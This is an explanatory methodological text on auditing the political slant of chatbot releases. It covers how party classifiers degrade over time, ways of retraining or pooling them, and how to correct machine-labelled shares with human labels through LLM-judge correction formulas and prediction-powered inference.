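Luu and colleagues found that extra pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 barely helped a 2015 party classifier, whereas labelled tweets from 2020 helped a lot. Extra pretraining helped more in a task about terms in computer science abstracts, but the model seems to have benefited from seeing more scientific writing of any age. With labels from 1980–99, it scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–16. Extra pretraining on the newer abstracts raised the score to 66.8, and extra pretraining on the old ones raised it to 66.4.

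Extra pretraining helped more in a task about terms in computer science abstracts, but the gain seems to have come from seeing more scientific writing of any age. A model trained on labels from 1980–99 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–16. Pretraining on the newer abstracts raised this to 66.8, and pretraining on the old ones raised it to 66.4.

Luu and colleagues warn that new labels can be expensive, but party classifiers mostly avoid this cost because the roll of members supplies them. However, retraining makes a classifier less accurate on older text, and so does updating a single classifier continuously. Nylund and colleagues trained a small T5 model on tweets in order, month by month. Its score on each year's tweets peaked at the end of that year and then gradually fell. An auditor who keeps only the latest version will therefore be poorly equipped to score early releases.

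Another option is to train on many years at once. Nylund and colleagues trained a small T5 model on all six years of tweets, and its macro F1 averaged 78.5 across those years, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model. The multi-year model also had six times as much training data, which may explain part of the gain.

Sapiro-Gheiler trained classifiers on all ten Senates together. The support vector machine was right 90% of the time overall, and between 81% and 98% on individual sessions. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because its training data covered every period in the test and included the same senators' speeches from other sessions. Pooling did not improve naive Bayes, which was right 73% of the time on the combined data, the same as the average for the single-session versions.

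Decision trees trained on one session often mistook each party for the other after the Senate majority changed, but the pooled tree, trained on all ten sessions, was right 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the session. Its training data included sessions with each party in the majority, so words tied to being in the majority no longer identified one party.

None of these tests shows how a pooled classifier performs on speech from after its training data ends, the case that matters for future chatbot releases. Luu and colleagues expected pooling to help but didn't test it. Pooling also makes the reference point less specific, because "closer to the Democrats" then means closer to an average of Democrats over many years.

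### Weights that change from year to year

Another option is a model that estimates new phrase weights for each period but keeps the periods connected. Hofmarcher and colleagues built one for Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017. For each session, the expected number of times phrase v appears in speech i is

Σ θ_ik × β_kv × exp(x × η_kv)

where the sum runs over 25 topics. Here θ_ik is how much speech i is about topic k, and β_kv is how often a neutral speaker uses the phrase on that topic. The speaker's position is x, and η_kv is the phrase's lean. If η is 0.7, a speaker at +1 uses the phrase about twice as often as a neutral speaker, and one at −1 uses it about half as often.

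The researchers estimated the model separately for each session, starting from the previous session's estimates. This helps keep the topics matched and the Democrats on the same side of the scale. But it doesn't keep the scale's zero or unit constant, so a position of 0.5 may not mean the same in 1995 as in 2015. The model also doesn't use party labels, and the parties' positions overlapped heavily in the 1980s, so the scale may have measured something other than party in those years.

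Connecting sessions more firmly requires something that stays fixed. DW-NOMINATE scores, as Sapiro-Gheiler uses them, stay the same for a legislator's whole career, which makes sessions comparable but assumes that legislators don't change. Stored chatbot answers are a better anchor because their text doesn't change. If a researcher updates the classifier's weights and the same answers get different scores, the shift must come from the update.

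Nylund and colleagues tried to cover different years with less computation. They fine-tuned T5 on tweets from one year, then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. A model built from the average of the 2015 and 2020 differences had an F1 of 78 on the years in between, compared with about 70 for either year's model alone and 83 for models trained on the right year. This could help with an archive that has gaps, but Congress publishes speeches every year, so retraining is usually possible and works better.

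The researchers also tried to update a 2015 classifier for later years using only unlabelled newer tweets. The larger models improved on the later years, but the researchers tested hundreds of settings and reported the best one for each year. Picking the best setting requires labelled tweets from the target year, which the method was meant to avoid. Scaling up the changes from 2015 sometimes helped too, so the newer tweets may not explain the improvement.

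### Choosing a classifier that lasts

If retraining only delays the problem, it would help to start with a classifier that ages slowly. *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) compared six language models and word representations and six classification algorithms. They were tested on tweets for and against gender equality, positive and negative tweets on any topic, and Amazon book reviews. None of the tasks involved predicting political party.

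The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but has more training text and a larger vocabulary, gave more consistent results than BERT across the three datasets. The type of text also mattered a great deal. BERT lost more than 10% of its performance on gender-equality tweets from five years later, while book-review classifiers performed about as well on newer reviews.

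Alkhalifa and colleagues also found that the classifier that did best in its own year usually stayed the best, and they recommend choosing on that basis. That advice looks risky for party classifiers. Sapiro-Gheiler's decision tree beat the support vector machine on the 1997–98 Senate, but ten years later the tree was right 24% of the time and the support vector machine was right 68% of the time.

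Their most useful result for chatbot audits may be a warning sign that needs no labels. The familiarity score compares the vocabulary of the training texts with that of the new texts:

familiarity = words in both ÷ words only in the new texts

If a release uses 10,000 different words and the training speeches contain 8,000 of them, the familiarity score is 8,000 / 2,000 = 4. If the speeches contain only 6,000 of the 10,000 words in a later release, the score is 1.5. Familiarity and performance had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.58 in the three datasets, so familiarity accounted for about a quarter to a third of the variation. A falling score is a good reason to check a classifier, but a steady score is less reassuring because the score doesn't change when one party stops using a phrase and the other adopts it.

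### Scoring every release with both classifiers

A researcher who updates a classifier should keep the old one and the full text of all earlier chatbot answers. Both classifiers can then score the answers from both chatbot releases.

As in the earlier invented example, 30% of the answers in each release sound Republican, here by either year's standards. Each classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 on answers from its own period. Both rates fall to 0.65 when the old classifier scores the later answers, and to 0.75 when the new classifier scores the earlier ones. The table shows the share of answers that each classifier labels Republican.

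| | Earlier release | Later release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 36% | 44% | +8 points |
| New classifier | 40% | 36% | −4 points |

Each column gives both classifiers' scores for the same answers, so any difference must come from the classifiers. The scores differ by 4 points on the earlier release and by 8 on the later one. Each row uses the same classifier for both releases, so a change across a row means either that the chatbot's slant changed or that the classifier is less accurate on one release. Here the old classifier falsely shows a shift to the right, and the new one falsely shows a shift to the left.

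A researcher who scored each release once, with the classifier of its day, would compare 36% with 36% and correctly find no change, but only because the example assumes that both classifiers are equally accurate on their own period and that the parties haven't moved. With real data, this comparison would mix changes in the chatbot, the parties and the classifier.

If the true share had risen from 30% to 45%, the old classifier would show a rise of 12.5 points and the new one a rise of 6.5. When accuracy falls equally for both parties, the two classifiers tend to err in opposite directions, so a change that both show is more likely to be real. But disagreement between them doesn't prove that nothing changed. If the true share had fallen to 15%, the old classifier would show a rise of 3.5 points and the new one a fall of 14.5.

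Research on offensive language has already shown how much ratings can change when a classifier is updated without such a check. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is. Its owners update it, often without notice. By 2020, the service had rated 21,744 prompts as toxic in a standard collection of about 100,000. When the researchers submitted the same prompts in February 2023, it rated 11,676 as toxic.

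They also rescored saved outputs from HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models. HELM had been running for about six months and had been comparing old scores for some models with newer scores for others. Rescoring changed the toxicity scores of 13 models and altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, even though its outputs were the same.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing models' outputs with the scoring date. They also suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins the comparison, and rescoring everything if the results for that set change. Rescoring the set would catch an unannounced update to an online language-model grader, but it wouldn't show that a fixed classifier had become outdated, because such a classifier always gives the same texts the same scores.

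### Correcting the share with human labels

If the two classifiers disagree, people need to label a random sample of answers from each release. Their instructions must name the year of the comparison, since an answer may sound like the Republicans of 2012 but not those of 2026. It's best to label the answers soon after each release because, as Luu and colleagues point out, labels from a different period than the text can be anachronistic.

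With the sensitivity and specificity from those labels, the researcher can reverse the earlier formula for the observed share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old classifier and the later release in the table, this gives (0.44 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They argue that researchers can reuse the error rates from one set of answers on another, even if the true share differs, provided that the grader's errors depend only on the true label.

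An ageing classifier breaks that condition. Correcting the later release's score with the old rates of 0.85 would give (0.44 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or 41%. The false rise would then be 11 points, compared with 8 points in the uncorrected scores.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. On a set of difficult biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

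That interval is so wide because the grader was close to chance on Gemma's answers. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. When both rates are 0.85, the divisor is 0.70, so a one-point error in the observed share becomes a 1.4-point error in the result. When both are 0.55, the divisor is 0.10 and the same error becomes 10 points. When both are exactly 0.50, the classifier's output carries no information about the true share and the formula divides by zero, which is the one case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude.

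### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

There is a way to use the classifier without letting its weaknesses ruin the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the human labels and use the machine's output only to adjust them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ, which for this purpose amounts to

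estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in the other answers − classifier's share in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 answers and find that 33% sound Republican. The classifier labels 47% of the same 200 Republican, but only 44% of the thousands of answers nobody has read. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many Republican-sounding answers, and the estimate should come down. With λ = 1 it falls by the full three-point gap, to 30%, and with λ = 0.25 it falls by a quarter of the gap, to about 32%. The classifier's general tendency to label too many answers Republican cancels out because it affects both of its shares.

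*PPI++* (2023) sets λ according to how well the classifier predicts the human labels. If the classifier performs close to chance, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

The next table compares the methods for a true share of 30%, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of machine-scored answers. The figures are approximate margins of error at 95% confidence, calculated from the standard formulas.

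| Sensitivity and specificity | Human labels alone | Reversed error formula | Human labels adjusted by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | ±6.4 points | ±7.1 points | ±4.7 points |
| 0.65 | ±6.4 points | ±22 points | ±6.1 points |
| 0.55 | ±6.4 points | ±69 points | ±6.3 points |

The reversed formula does worse than ignoring the classifier in every row. For a true share of 30%, it does better only when both rates are above about 0.87. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they compared seven language-model graders with people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected scores to beat human labels alone, though one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

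The adjusted estimate does best in every row, though a classifier at 0.65 adds almost nothing. The adjusted estimate can still overstate a difference between models. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers to report the grader's error rates separately for each model, and to make weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

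Design-based supervised learning, which Kostikova and colleagues used for German debates, works on the same principle. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), who developed the method, showed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* why even a good classifier needs correction. In a simulation with 90% accurate machine labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction requires every document to have a known chance of selection for human labelling, so if a researcher labels only the answers that look political, the correction is not guaranteed to work for the rest.

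Measuring a change between releases takes more labels than measuring a single release, because both estimates contain error. To measure the difference between two releases to within 5 points, a researcher would need about 650 human labels per release, or about 360 with the help of a classifier whose rates are both 0.85. Using the same prompts for both releases would probably reduce these numbers, since some of the variation between answers comes from the prompts and would cancel out.
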